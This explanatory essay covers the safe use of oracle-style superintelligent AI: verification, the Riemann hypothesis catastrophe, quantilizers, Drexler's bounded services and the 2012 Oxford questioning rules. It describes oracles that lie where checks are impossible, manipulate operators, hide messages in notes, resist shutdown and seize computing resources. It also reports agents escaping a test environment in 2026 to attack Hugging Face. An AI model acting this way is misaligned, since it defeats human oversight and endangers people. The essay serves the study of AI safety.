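# Asking a superintelligent AI to solve problems its operators cannot solve

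## What it means to ask a machine for answers one cannot find

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at most intellectual tasks. Nobody has established that one exists, but for well over a decade researchers have asked how people could use one safely. Much of that work concerns a use that sounds modest, which is solving technical problems that the system's operators cannot solve themselves. The operators are the people who ask the questions and decide what to do with the answers.

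Operators who ask a superintelligent machine to solve a problem they cannot solve may have no way to tell whether its answer is right or safe to use. The machine may also reach the stated goal in a way nobody wanted. A client who hires a structural engineer can't do the engineer's calculations either, but a second engineer can check them, and the first could lose their licence for bad work. If a machine outclasses every human in the field, there may be nobody who can check its answer.

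Mathematicians have already been in this position. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 that he had found with the company's model Claude, and wrote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

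### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

A machine that only answers questions is usually called an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines it as an AI that acts in the world only through its answers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later compared oracles with two other types in his book *Superintelligence*, and Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading-group guide to the book, summarises the distinction. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world without waiting for orders, pursuing goals that may be very long-range.

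Suppose a town wants its river to stop flooding. An oracle provides drawings for a flood wall. A genie builds the wall, then stops. A sovereign has a standing goal of keeping the town dry, and it decides for itself whether to build a wall, reroute the river or move the town.

An oracle can be as narrow as a pocket calculator. Bostrom also imagined a mathematics oracle that would accept only questions in a formal language and answer them far better than human mathematicians could.

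Each of the three types can stand in for the others. Operators can ask an oracle for step-by-step instructions or for the program code of a genie, and following the instructions or running the code gives them roughly what the genie would have. An oracle can therefore achieve about as much as a genie. Its safety advantage is that a person decides whether to act on its answers, and that a machine that needs only a text channel is easier to confine than one that can act physically.

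A person who reviews a machine's plan before it is carried out may provide only limited protection. Grace raises this doubt about genies that describe the outcome of a command before carrying it out. The future is large and the description has to be short, so the machine must choose which details to mention. If it is wrong about what people care about, it may leave out the detail that would have made them object. A town council that cannot follow the hydraulics in the flood wall drawings has a similar problem. The pause before construction has some value, but the council can do little to check the design.

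An older dispute concerns whether an oracle, a machine that only answers questions, can work without goals. The idea appealed to people because if the machine needed no goals, nobody would have to worry about it having bad ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued against this in *Dreams of Friendliness*. Very few of a machine's possible outputs are correct answers to a hard question. To find those answers reliably, a system has to choose what to learn and which lines of thought to follow, and choosing well means steering toward a target. He thought people overlook this because telling someone the time doesn't feel like wanting anything.

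*Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, where much of this debate took place, argues that a system that pursues correct beliefs has a reason to acquire more computing power, because that helps it reach them. In the extreme case, it has a reason to turn everything outside its box into computers. The entry also describes Luke Muehlhauser's taxonomy of oracles, which allows for systems that have no goals and only compute outputs from inputs, though it lists goal-seeking behaviour as a possible danger even for these.

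Yudkowsky's argument seems to show that good answers require a search and that something must guide it, but not that the search will reach outside the machine. A chess program looks through millions of positions for a good move but never tries to acquire a second computer, because it searches only over chess moves. The conclusion depends on whether a machine that can answer questions about anything, including computers and its own operators, would stay within its subject in the same way. Neither side has settled this by argument alone.

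### Finding an answer and checking one

An oracle that nobody trusts can still be useful, provided its operators can check its answers. Whether they can depends on the problem. With more time, the operators could solve some problems themselves, such as long but routine calculations, so the machine only saves them labour. For other problems, they cannot find the answer but can recognise it when they see it. For a third kind, they can neither find the answer nor recognise it.

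Factoring shows how far apart finding and recognising can be. Take the task of finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8051. The plain method is to try the prime numbers in order. Dividing by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, dividing by 3 leaves 2, dividing by 5 leaves 1, and so on through 22 failures until the 23rd prime, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Someone who receives the pair 83 and 97 from elsewhere needs one multiplication:

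83 × 97 = 8051

A clever solver can factor 8051 without a search by noticing that it is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. The check is the same multiplication, with the same result, whether the pair came from insight, luck or a machine that lies whenever it can do so undetected.

Anyone can factor 8051 with some patience, so it only illustrates the gap between finding an answer and checking it. Operators really cannot find the factors of a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes. Trying primes in order could take something like 10²⁹⁷ divisions, and although much faster methods exist, none that is publicly known would finish on ordinary computers in any useful time. If an AI supplied the two factors, however, the operators could be certain of the answer by multiplying them together. The school method takes 90,000 products of single digits,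 which a laptop does in a fraction of a second.

The form of the answer makes the check possible. Suppose the operators had asked "Is 8051 prime?" and the oracle had replied "No." That reply is true, but the operators would have to trust it or search for a factor themselves. If the reply is "No, 83 divides it", they can confirm it with one division. The 83 is a certificate, meaning extra information that comes with an answer and lets a simple procedure confirm it. A mathematical proof is a certificate for a theorem. Finding a proof may take genius, but if somebody writes it out in a formal language, a program called a proof assistant can check it mechanically. This is how the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) could certify Alpöge's proof one day after its release.

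Most questions that people care about have no such certificate. A town can't confirm by multiplication that a wall will hold for a century. It can test a scale model and rerun the calculations, but it can't fully check the claim until the century has passed. Similarly, a three-year drug trial tests only part of the claim that a drug is safe, because harm might appear after twenty years.

Claims that something is absent are harder to check than claims that something is present. A machine that finds a flaw in a design can show it to the operators, but if it reports that there is no flaw, they have nothing to inspect. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that no counterexample exists, but a proof needs exact definitions, and nobody has them for "safe", "healthy" or "fair". Someone then has to judge the answer, and a machine that is good at finding answers may also be good at persuading the judge.

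Bostrom suggested checking a random sample of answers as a partial remedy when answers take a lot of work to check. If 5 per cent of an oracle's answers are false and the operators check 60 of them at random, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5 per cent. But this works only if the operators could have checked any of the answers. As Bostrom pointed out, a deceptive oracle can answer truthfully wherever it expects that a check is possible and lie everywhere else. The operators would then find no false answers in their sample, and would learn nothing about the questions for which they most needed help.

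### Where a failure can come from

The task above was to find two whole numbers that multiply to 8051. The pair 1 and 8051 passes the multiplication check but is useless. This is a failure of specification, meaning that the goal, test or statement given to the system differs from what the operators meant. The operators can easily fix this one by requiring both numbers to be larger than 1. In a question about floods or drugs, they may not know which requirements are missing, and programs that search automatically for high scores have a long record of finding such gaps. Formal proof has the same weakness. Lean, the proof assistant that checked Alpöge's work, confirms that an argument proves the claim at the top of the file, as Hindustan Times explained, but it cannot confirm that this claim correctly states the famous problem.

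A failure can also come from a system with aims of its own, which pursues something other than a correct answer to the current question. Bostrom's example is an oracle whose goal is to be accurate across all the questions it will ever receive, which gives it a reason to manipulate its operators into asking easier ones. This case is hard to separate from bad specification, because the designers chose that goal, but the remedies differ. Better wording fixes the 1 × 8051 problem, but no wording of any single question helps against a machine that manipulates the people who write the questions. A certificate helps only with the part of the answer it covers. If the oracle sends 83 and 97 along with a page of advice, multiplying the two numbers confirms that they are factors of 8051 but does not show whether the advice is sound.

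Some true answers are dangerous to have. Some widely used encryption is secure only because nobody can factor 600-digit numbers of the kind described above. If an oracle returns the two primes behind a bank's key, it has understood the question and answered truthfully, and its operators can quickly confirm the answer. But the operators, and anyone who copies the answer, can then impersonate the bank. Researchers call the risk from spreading true information an information hazard. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky asked whether an oracle would consider the consequences of its answers, care about them as its users do, and warn those users. An oracle built only to give correct answers would have no reason to consider the consequences or warn anyone about them.

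Checking helps least against this last danger, because a better check makes a hazardous answer more reliable and so more useful to anyone who wants to misuse it.

### Limits on conduct and limits on questions and answers

People who write about safety constraints on such machines mean two things. Some constraints limit what the system does while it looks for an answer. Operators might cut it off from the internet and give it a stored copy of reference material, allow it a fixed number of computing steps, or forbid it to use any computer but its own. Other constraints limit the questions and answers. Operators might refuse to ask about weapons, accept only yes or no, or cap the reply at twenty words.

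Containing a machine and restricting the questions it may be asked are not substitutes for each other. A perfectly sealed machine that stays within its allotted steps can still print the factors of a bank's key, and a system limited to a strict list of permitted questions can still break into other computers to answer one of them.

The less a machine may say, the less room it has to manipulate its readers, which is the argument for yes-or-no oracles. But such limits may also exclude the information that would let operators check an answer. "No, 8051 is not prime" fits into one bit, but the certificate, the factor 83, takes seven more. For the 600-digit number, the certificate takes about a thousand bits. Operators can solve this problem for factoring by accepting a number in a fixed format and refusing all prose. For a flood wall, it is hard to say what the fixed format would be.

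### The position in late 2026

In November 2026, Elon Musk and Yann LeCun publicly disagreed about whether superintelligence had already arrived. Musk said after the Riemann proof that it had, but El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) noted that he named no model and gave no specific evidence. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no car could yet drive itself under all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) covered the exchange and pointed out that researchers have no agreed threshold for superintelligence.

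Neither man's argument settles much. One proof, however great, is evidence about mathematics, and driving is a poor test of a definition that concerns intellectual tasks. Business Today's *Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'* reported a more careful argument from Wang, Meta's current AI chief. He said the hardest problems in nearly every other academic field are easier than the Riemann hypothesis, so the remaining obstacles to AI beating the best humans everywhere are know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. His forecast may turn out to be right, but those obstacles make up a large part of most practical problems.

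Even within mathematics, the record is uneven. OpenAI had to retract some of the 722 papers of AI-generated results that it released in October, according to CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026). Models that can solve hard problems also don't reliably understand what their operators want. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user is asking for. This is one commentator's view of one model, but if he is right, a model can already be better than its operators at solving a problem and still misread their request.

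The evidence supports a narrower claim than Musk's, that AI systems have gone beyond the people who use them on some mathematical problems. Nobody has established that any system is superintelligent in general, but operators can run into difficulty without that. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, observed that no human yet fully understands the proof.

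## A question about prime numbers that becomes a dangerous instruction

AI researchers have long used the Riemann hypothesis in a story about a harmless request that ends in catastrophe. The hypothesis concerns a function whose zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed among the whole numbers. It states that all the zeros, apart from an infinite family that mathematicians fully understand, lie on a single straight line. In the story, operators give a superintelligent machine the single goal of finding out whether the hypothesis is true. More computing power would help, so the machine takes over other computers, then builds new ones until it has turned all the matter it can reach, including the operators' bodies, into computers.

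### Where the story comes from

Most accounts credit the idea to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* reports that he once suggested a version in which a program takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers.

Other evidence for the attribution is thin. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, recalled a conversation from about 1990, when Minsky chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky's example was a machine that might convert the resources of the universe into computers while trying to play perfect chess. His other example, an infant learning a language as a subgoal of getting a drink of water, shows that a subgoal can be a far bigger undertaking than the goal it serves.

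The Riemann version appears in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), in which Yudkowsky's machine converts the solar system and exterminates humanity along the way. The passage does not mention Minsky, and *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, credits him only "possibly". In Bostrom's version, in *Superintelligence* (2014), the machine also converts the solar system rather than just the Earth, including the atoms of whoever once cared about the answer. Minsky warned in print in 1984 that a slight accident of careless design could lead powerful machines to put their goals ahead of ours. The idea is very probably his, but the Riemann wording is second-hand.

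The choice of problem makes no difference to the argument, since any hard one would do.

### The premises

The story depends on four claims:

1. From all the plans open to it, the machine chooses the one with the highest chance of a correct answer.
2. More computing power always raises that chance, if only slightly.
3. Nothing in the goal counts against taking the computing power.
4. The machine is able to take it.

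Bostrom's wider case for the danger of superintelligence depends on the last claim, that a superintelligence has the means to bring any resources on Earth under its control. People often leave this claim out, but *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists it as a separate thesis.

Even if the machine finds a proof in a week and checks it twice, converting the solar system into processors could still reduce the chance of an undetected fault, perhaps from one in a billion to one in a trillion. A person would not bother, but a system that ranks plans only by the chance of a correct answer puts the conversion plan higher, however small the gap. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2001 that the gain from converting the solar system may be tiny, but it is enough to determine the choice if no part of the goal gives any value to the solar system as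 it is.

Taking the computers may also fail, which lowers the chance of an answer. Suppose the machine has a 90 per cent chance of settling the hypothesis on the computer it has, and a 99.9 per cent chance with every computer on Earth. If it tries to seize them and fails, the operators switch it off and it settles nothing. When f is the probability of failure, the attempt gives a correct answer with probability

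(1 − f) × 0.999

which beats 0.9 as long as f is below about 0.099. This machine would accept almost a one-in-ten risk of failure. If it already had a 99.9 per cent chance and could only reach 99.99, the same calculation gives a limit of about one in 1,100. So the argument has little force for easy questions or weak machines, and most force when a very capable machine faces a problem that is hard even for it.

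The claim that nothing in the goal counts against the seizure assumes that the designers made the proof the machine's only goal. Yudkowsky thought that doing so would be "sheer gibbering stupidity", and he traced the disaster to the context it leaves out. People want a proof for some further purpose, they need somebody alive to read it, and they don't want it badly enough to kill six billion people. A machine that sought the proof only as a service to people would have a reason to notice that it was about to destroy them. He also expected smaller mistakes of the same kind to show up in the laboratory first.

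A superintelligence would probably know that its operators didn't mean this. But that knowledge would change its choice of plan only if its goal gave weight to what they meant, and the goal in the story doesn't.

### Three repairs

Operators could add a rule that the machine may use only the computer it runs on, but the designers then have to define "use". The machine could gain a second computer without operating it directly, by asking an operator to run a calculation on a laptop or by printing a program and suggesting that somebody try it on larger hardware. The rule also doesn't limit time, so if the machine needs another century on the same hardware, its goal gives it a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

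A stricter rule would forbid any effect on the world apart from the answers, but no plan could satisfy it. *Dreams of Friendliness* considers a goal that gives infinite negative value to every other effect. Even a spinning hard drive pulls very slightly on the matter around it, and small disturbances can grow into large ones, as they do in weather. Every plan would therefore score minus infinity, and the goal could not rank one above another. Designers could tell the machine to ignore effects below a certain size, but a persuasive sentence may change a great deal while moving very little matter.

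Physical barriers don't depend on the wording of the goal. If the operators cut the network cable, the machine may not be able to take over more computers. Yudkowsky answered that the people who read its messages are not secure systems either.

Suppose instead that the machine may stop once it is 99 per cent sure. It no longer has a reason to pursue the last billionth of certainty, but the rule doesn't restrict how it reaches 99 per cent. Converting the solar system would also get it there, and the rule doesn't rank that plan below a week of calculation. Which plan the machine follows may depend on which one its search finds first.

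The same danger returns if the machine maximises its chance of reaching the target. If calculation alone has an 80 per cent chance of success and seizing more resources has a 95 per cent chance, the machine will seize the resources. It also can never be completely certain that it has reached the target. Bostrom made this point about a machine told to produce a fixed number of paperclips, which could keep recounting them and building better equipment to count them.

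The 99 per cent rule is also too weak for a mathematician. Computers have checked more than ten trillion zeros without finding one off the line. A machine might reach 99 per cent confidence from that evidence alone and answer "true" at once, and the operators would learn nothing new.

A one-hour limit helps more, because rebuilding the solar system takes longer than that. If only the answer at the end of the hour counts, the machine gains nothing from projects that would help only later. But breaking into other computers can take minutes, and a deadline makes extra hardware more valuable because it can partly make up for the lost time. Programs the machine has started elsewhere will also keep running after the hour unless somebody stops them.

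The designers also have to decide what the machine does after it finishes. Yudkowsky considered a machine that has achieved a goal no later event can undo, so every further action has zero value. He thought it might become inactive, but it might also pursue a leftover subgoal or act at random. Cutting the power avoids that problem, but a machine that values a correct answer no matter when it arrives will treat the switch as an obstacle.

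The limits work better together than alone. A machine with its own hardware, no network and one hour to run has far fewer ways to cause harm than the one in the story. But the operators are still blocking those ways one at a time, and the system is better than they are at finding them.

### Choices inside the machine

Yudkowsky argues that even a machine that only answers questions has to act, because finding a good answer requires steering its search. To settle the Riemann hypothesis, a machine has to decide whether to compute more zeros, develop a new theory or improve its own search code, and how much memory to give each. These decisions are actions, even though they take place inside the computer. *Dreams of Friendliness* lists choosing efficient strategies, improving the code and acquiring information as subgoals of answering. Writing a faster routine and getting a faster processor can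 both speed up a search, and a general planner has no built-in reason to consider only the first.

Yudkowsky concluded that the designers of an oracle would have to define "answering questions", "from the programmers" and "the way the programmers meant them" for a machine that may divide up the world differently from people. He did not rule out building an oracle, but doing so would therefore still involve the hard part of making a machine safe. This is less clear for a program that searches only within its own subject, as a chess program does.

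### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that researchers had usually pictured superintelligence as a mind inside a rational agent, an idea they took from idealised models of human decision makers. He proposed viewing AI systems as services. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) explains that a service turns inputs into outputs. According to Lee's *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (2021), each service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time, and it may be superintelligent within its task.

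For the Riemann hypothesis, the service might be a theorem prover that receives a formal statement and a thousand hours of processor time, and returns either a proof or a report that it found none. Two of the repairs above put similar limits in the machine's goal. Here, separate software allots the hours, and the prover searches only through steps of proofs. Seizing a data centre is not a step in a proof, so the search never considers it. The argument fails at its opening claim because the prover does not choose from all the plans open to a general agent. Developers who want a better prover can improve it between runs.

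Drexler's 2015 report had suggested a way to keep such a prover narrow. Developers would have an AI system compress a learner into the smallest version that can still learn, and then teach that version only the field it needs. Compression would remove vocabulary, which takes up a lot of space and can be taught again later. A system that has never been exposed to Chinese can't guess the contents of a Chinese dictionary, however intelligent it is. A prover trained only on mathematics might likewise have no information about the existence of other computers. The operators could also restore a saved copy after each task, so that the prover kept nothing from earlier questions.

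The same report gives two reasons for caution. It can be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system could infer from small amounts of everyday knowledge about the world, and people can combine safe components into a risky whole.

Developers did not follow this path. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the 2019 report, objects that Drexler had neglected foundation models, large models trained once on very broad data and then adapted to many tasks. A mathematics service built on such a model starts with a great deal of information about computers, networks and people. Drexler wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. He may be right about how companies organise their services, but building those services on a general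 model removes the protection that comes from a system lacking such information.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how AI agents can go beyond a task that looks limited. The company was testing agents on hacking exercises, some of which had no legitimate solution because of a mistake. Hundreds of the agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in an interview that the agents had worked hard to get themselves better internet infrastructure, which nobody had asked them to do, because they thought it might be useful to the group in general.

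This is evidence that a system can gather resources as a by-product of an ordinary task. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the story, because these agents were already doing hacking exercises and gained access only to some computers, far short of taking over the planet. For Drexler's proposal, it suggests that developers must enforce the resource limits themselves rather than rely on the task description.

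His reply shows that operators could get superhuman answers without building the machine in the story, but someone may still build it. According to Slate Star Codex, Drexler accepts that someone will eventually build a general agent, and one that could make money without supervision would obviously be profitable.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a different remedy in *Quantilizers* (2016). Her design, which she called a quantilizer, keeps the general planner but limits how strongly it favours the highest-scoring plan. The designers start with a distribution of plans they trust, such as those that competent human mathematicians would propose. The system ranks these plans by how well they are likely to achieve the goal, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one at random in proportion to its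 original probability.

The plans in the top fraction have a total probability of q in the trusted distribution. Once the system discards the rest, the probabilities of the remaining plans must add up to 1, so each grows by a factor of 1/q. Expected harm is the sum of each plan's harm multiplied by its probability, so the safety guarantee is that it grows by a factor of at most 1/q, provided no plan has negative harm.

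Take a million equally likely plans, one of which is a disaster, and set q = 0.001. The system keeps the best 1,000 plans. If the disaster is among them, the system draws it with probability one in 1,000, and otherwise never. The formula gives the same limit:

(1/1,000,000) ÷ 0.001 = 1/1,000

A maximiser offers no such limit. It always picks the plan with the highest score, which in the Riemann story is the disastrous one.

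The bound holds even if the ranking is badly wrong, so the design is attractive when the goal has gaps. Nobody has to list the forbidden plans or define "this computer". Human mathematicians hardly ever propose seizing the world's computers, so a quantilizer that draws on their plans will hardly ever do it either. A larger q lowers the bound but makes the system less capable. With q = 0.1, the bound falls to one in 100,000, but the system only does as well as a random pick from the top tenth of human plans. With q at one in a million, only one plan remains and the bound is 1, so it gives no protection.

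The guarantee depends on the trusted distribution's disaster rate. Operators would need to know that this rate really is one in a million, and they can't learn that from a few thousand harmless examples. In practice the distribution would probably come from a model trained to imitate people. If the model's errors raised the disaster rate to one in a thousand, the bound at q = 0.001 would again be 1. The plans must also be as safe when a machine carries them out as when a person does. A plan to rent extra processors is harmless when one mathematician carries it out, but less safe when the system carrying it out can use every processor on the market. The method also doesn't address how the system generates and ranks the plans, so Yudkowsky's worry about choices inside the machine remains.

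The bound applies to one draw. If a quantilizer makes 1,000 independent draws, each with the full one-in-1,000 risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

The trusted distribution may contain almost no solutions to problems that the operators cannot solve. Suppose that one in a billion human plans would lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even if the system ranked those plans above all others, it would need a q of about two in a billion to have an even chance of drawing one. With the same one-in-a-million disaster rate, the formula then gives an upper limit of 500 on the probability of disaster, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1.

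## The Oxford rules of 2012 for questioning a superintelligence

Operators can limit what they ask a machine as well as how it chooses among plans, which Taylor's quantilizer limits. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave advice on this in *Thinking inside the box*, published in *Minds and Machines* in June 2012. They also discussed sealed hardware and Yudkowsky's role-plays, in which a person playing a confined AI tried to talk a gatekeeper into releasing it. They claimed only that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, not that any of these measures would make it safe.

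### Predictions and problems

The paper distinguishes predictions, which ask "what would happen if" people did something, from problems, which ask "how can we achieve" some result. It treats problems as riskier because they leave the choice of means to the oracle, whereas someone who asks for a prediction has already chosen the action. If a town asks what would happen if it raised its flood wall by a metre, the answer concerns a plan that people thought of and understand. If it asks how to stop the floods, the oracle may propose anything, including measures whose dangers nobody in the town would recognise.

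A prediction can change what people do. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of a respected question-answering system that predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. The forecast may cause investors to lose confidence and the company to fail as a result.

Armstrong later described a stranger case in *Predicting perverse donors*. A donor has written a cheque for £1,000,000 to a charity, but before handing it over asks the charity to predict the gift, and will then give one pound less than the charity predicts. The only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives one pound more, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The original cheque has no effect on either answer. Armstrong thought that real forecasts would usually stay close to what would have happened anyway, unless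 they suggested a new course of action. For example, if an AI predicts that a profitable firm will earn nothing next year, the owner may close it and so make the prediction true.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. A forecast of 90 triggers the care, so the risk falls to 20 and the forecast is 70 points too high. A forecast of 70 doesn't trigger it, so the risk stays at 90 and the forecast is only 20 points too low. A predictor scored only on accuracy therefore does best by forecasting 70, which leaves the patient without the extra care.

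The doctors could ask for two predictions, one with extra care and one without. If the honest answers are a 20 per cent risk with the care and a 90 per cent risk without it, the doctors will give the care. But they can score the predictor only on the option they choose, and the 90 per cent risk is easier to forecast. An honest forecast of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 with the care and 0.09 without it. The predictor can therefore get a better expected score by falsely claiming that the care would push the risk above 90 per cent, so that the doctors withhold it.

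Hudson proves that operators can remove this incentive by asking two or more predictors and scoring each on how far it beats the others. A case that is easier to predict then helps all of them equally, so none gains by steering the choice. The main proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and Hudson tested the method only in a toy environment.

Asking an oracle to solve problems still gives it more freedom than asking it for predictions. But the oracle regains some of that freedom when people use its forecasts to choose between actions.

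### The rules for questions and answers

Operators should keep questions and answers narrow. The authors compare a question about bulldozers with one about the world economy. If someone asks how to make a bulldozer push more earth, the answer concerns engines, blades and tracks, and a mistake would probably result in a bad bulldozer. Advice on the world economy would involve nearly everything people do. To give it, the oracle would need a detailed understanding of human behaviour, and an error or hidden purpose in the advice could affect everyone.

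Operators should also avoid long conversations, because every reply is another chance to influence the reader. Twenty yes-or-no answers can encode any of about a million (2²⁰) messages. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, says that limiting the oracle to a few possible replies slows such an attack, an idea that later designers developed. It also warns that the oracle could still steer human development through the content of those replies.

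People should be able to check the answers independently. The companion paper describes a strict version of this rule, in which operators ask only questions they could solve themselves given enough time. After the oracle has answered, they check, say, a thousand answers chosen at random. If all thousand are right, the operators can be about 95 per cent confident that no more than 3 in 1,000 of its answers are wrong. Because the operators could check any answer, the oracle can't identify questions it can safely lie about, as it could with the sampling Bostrom suggested. But the strict version excludes problems that people can't solve at all.

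Solutions should be reversible and understandable. Reversibility matters because some mistakes can't be undone. For example, nobody can recall an engineered microbe once it has spread. Understanding protects against what the companion paper calls "poison pills", harmful features hidden in brilliant technology. If engineers know why each part of a design is there, a part with a second purpose is harder to hide. However, requiring solutions to be understandable may rule out some of the best ones, because they may be too complicated for any human to follow.

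The 2012 paper also proposes that operators publish their questions in advance and ask only those that 90% of voters approve. The list might include questions about AI safety, which the paper suggests as a use for an oracle. A superintelligent oracle would give its owners an enormous advantage, and a public vote makes it harder for them to ask how to win a war or corner a market. If the operators also stick to the list, an early answer can't tempt them into asking an easier question next.

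Among a thousand voters, 101 opponents could block a question whose answer would save many lives. Voters also judge the question without seeing the answer, so they may approve a harmless-sounding question that has a dangerous answer.

The Future of Humanity Institute also asked LessWrong's readers for safe questions, and their replies in *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* suggest that nobody can tell whether a question is safe from its wording alone. One reader proposed telling the oracle to use no more than 100 kWh of energy. Someone replied that it could spend that energy on creating another machine, which would do the rest of the work and bring back the answer. Another reader observed that the risk also depends on the oracle's design, goal, knowledge and containment, and on what people do with the answer.

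### Why accuracy is hard to define

Even an oracle whose only goal is accuracy needs a definition of accuracy. For a yes-or-no forecast, its designers can use the squared error. If the oracle gives rain a probability of 0.8 and it rains, its penalty is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. As long as its forecasts don't affect the weather, it minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its actual probability estimates.

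There is no such formula for "What would happen if the town raised its flood wall?" The reply "The wall would be higher" is accurate, and so is a correct list of the positions of every water molecule in the river for the next century, but neither helps the town council.

The council wants informative accuracy, meaning an answer that is true and tells people what they need to know. The paper calls this an AI-complete problem, meaning that an AI that could solve it could reasonably be expected to solve all the other major outstanding problems in AI too. Picking the right facts is hard because the choice depends on what the council already knows, what it cares about and how its members will understand a sentence. Designers who could specify all of that would have done much of the work of making an AI safe.

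The operators could instead try to score the oracle by its effect on readers. If the score depends on how much closer readers' beliefs come to the truth, the oracle has a reason to choose topics on which readers are easy to correct, or to influence what they believe about everything else. If the score depends on how informative readers find the answer, the oracle has a reason to please them. Developers who train language models on human ratings face a version of this problem, because raters can reward an answer that only seems informative.

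### Resetting the oracle between questions

The 2012 paper also considers resetting the oracle to a saved copy after each answer. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) describes the purpose as preventing long-term social engineering, in which the oracle manipulates its users through a series of answers. A reset oracle has no record of which arguments worked on whom. If its goal covers only the current answer, it also gains nothing from making the next question easier. The operators can put the same question in ten different wordings and compare the replies, since no copy has access to the others' answers.

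But the operators keep their memories after a reset. If an answer has changed their minds, the wording of their questions to the next copy may reveal the new belief. A reset also leaves the AI's goal unchanged. The goal of Bostrom's oracle covers all future questions, so each new copy still gains if those questions are easier. Because the copies are identical, each may also be able to work out what the others will do without remembering anything.

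This makes agreement between copies weak evidence, since all ten may tell the same lie. The companion paper suggests asking several oracles that have different motives and no contact with one another, because they are less likely to settle on the same lie. Resetting an oracle does not help if its first answer is harmful enough by itself.

A reset also hinders long research projects, because the oracle has to start again each time. Operators could give it notes from its previous session, but those notes would carry information past the reset, including any messages the oracle had hidden in them.

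### A test case: tuberculosis

Suppose the operators want to ask an oracle, "How can we cure tuberculosis?" Doctors already cure most cases with several months of combined antibiotics, so the oracle could correctly reply "With the drugs you have," even though the disease still kills more than a million people a year. The wording also allows harmful methods, such as killing everyone who carries the bacteria. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives a similar example, in which an AI could meet the goal "cure this person's cancer" by killing her and destroying all her cells.

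The operators could narrow the question to "What would kill the strains that resist present drugs?" Bleach would. They could require the treatment to be safe for patients, but nobody can check that quickly. Instead, they could give the oracle a list of 1,000 medicines that doctors already prescribe for other diseases, at their usual doses. The question then becomes:

"Which three of these 1,000 medicines, used together, would kill the most bacteria of this strain in a laboratory dish within 14 days?"

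This version meets most of the rules. It is narrow and needs one short reply. Doctors know the medicines, and laboratory staff can sterilise the dish afterwards. The answer can no longer be a treatment that spreads by itself, such as an engineered virus that attacks the bacteria. Nine-tenths of voters would probably approve.

The oracle would still be useful. There are 166,167,000 ways to choose three medicines from 1,000, far too many for a laboratory to test. A single two-week experiment can show whether the three the oracle proposes work, though not whether they are the best three.

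It is still a problem rather than a prediction. To turn it into a prediction, the operators would have to name three medicines and ask how many bacteria would survive. They would then have to search the 166 million combinations themselves or ask the AI about each one.

The rules turned a question about ending a disease into one about a single step in drug research, although people could not easily take that step alone. A drug combination that works in a dish may not reach bacteria deep in the lungs, and three medicines that are safe separately may harm patients together, so doctors would still need years of trials. The oracle can't propose a new drug, a vaccine or a better diagnostic test. It also can't help patients who never see a doctor or who stop taking their pills.

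### Letting the oracle judge disruption

The last safeguard is a caveat that the oracle should not answer if the answer would be very disruptive. It addresses a gap in the other rules, because operators and voters can't foresee the effects of an answer they haven't seen. It might also stop some true answers that are dangerous to release.

The caveat probably makes no difference for the three medicines, but it could matter for the original question. A cheap, complete cure for tuberculosis would save more than a million lives a year, change health budgets and ruin some businesses. That is very disruptive by many neutral measures, so an oracle that took the caveat literally would withhold the cure.

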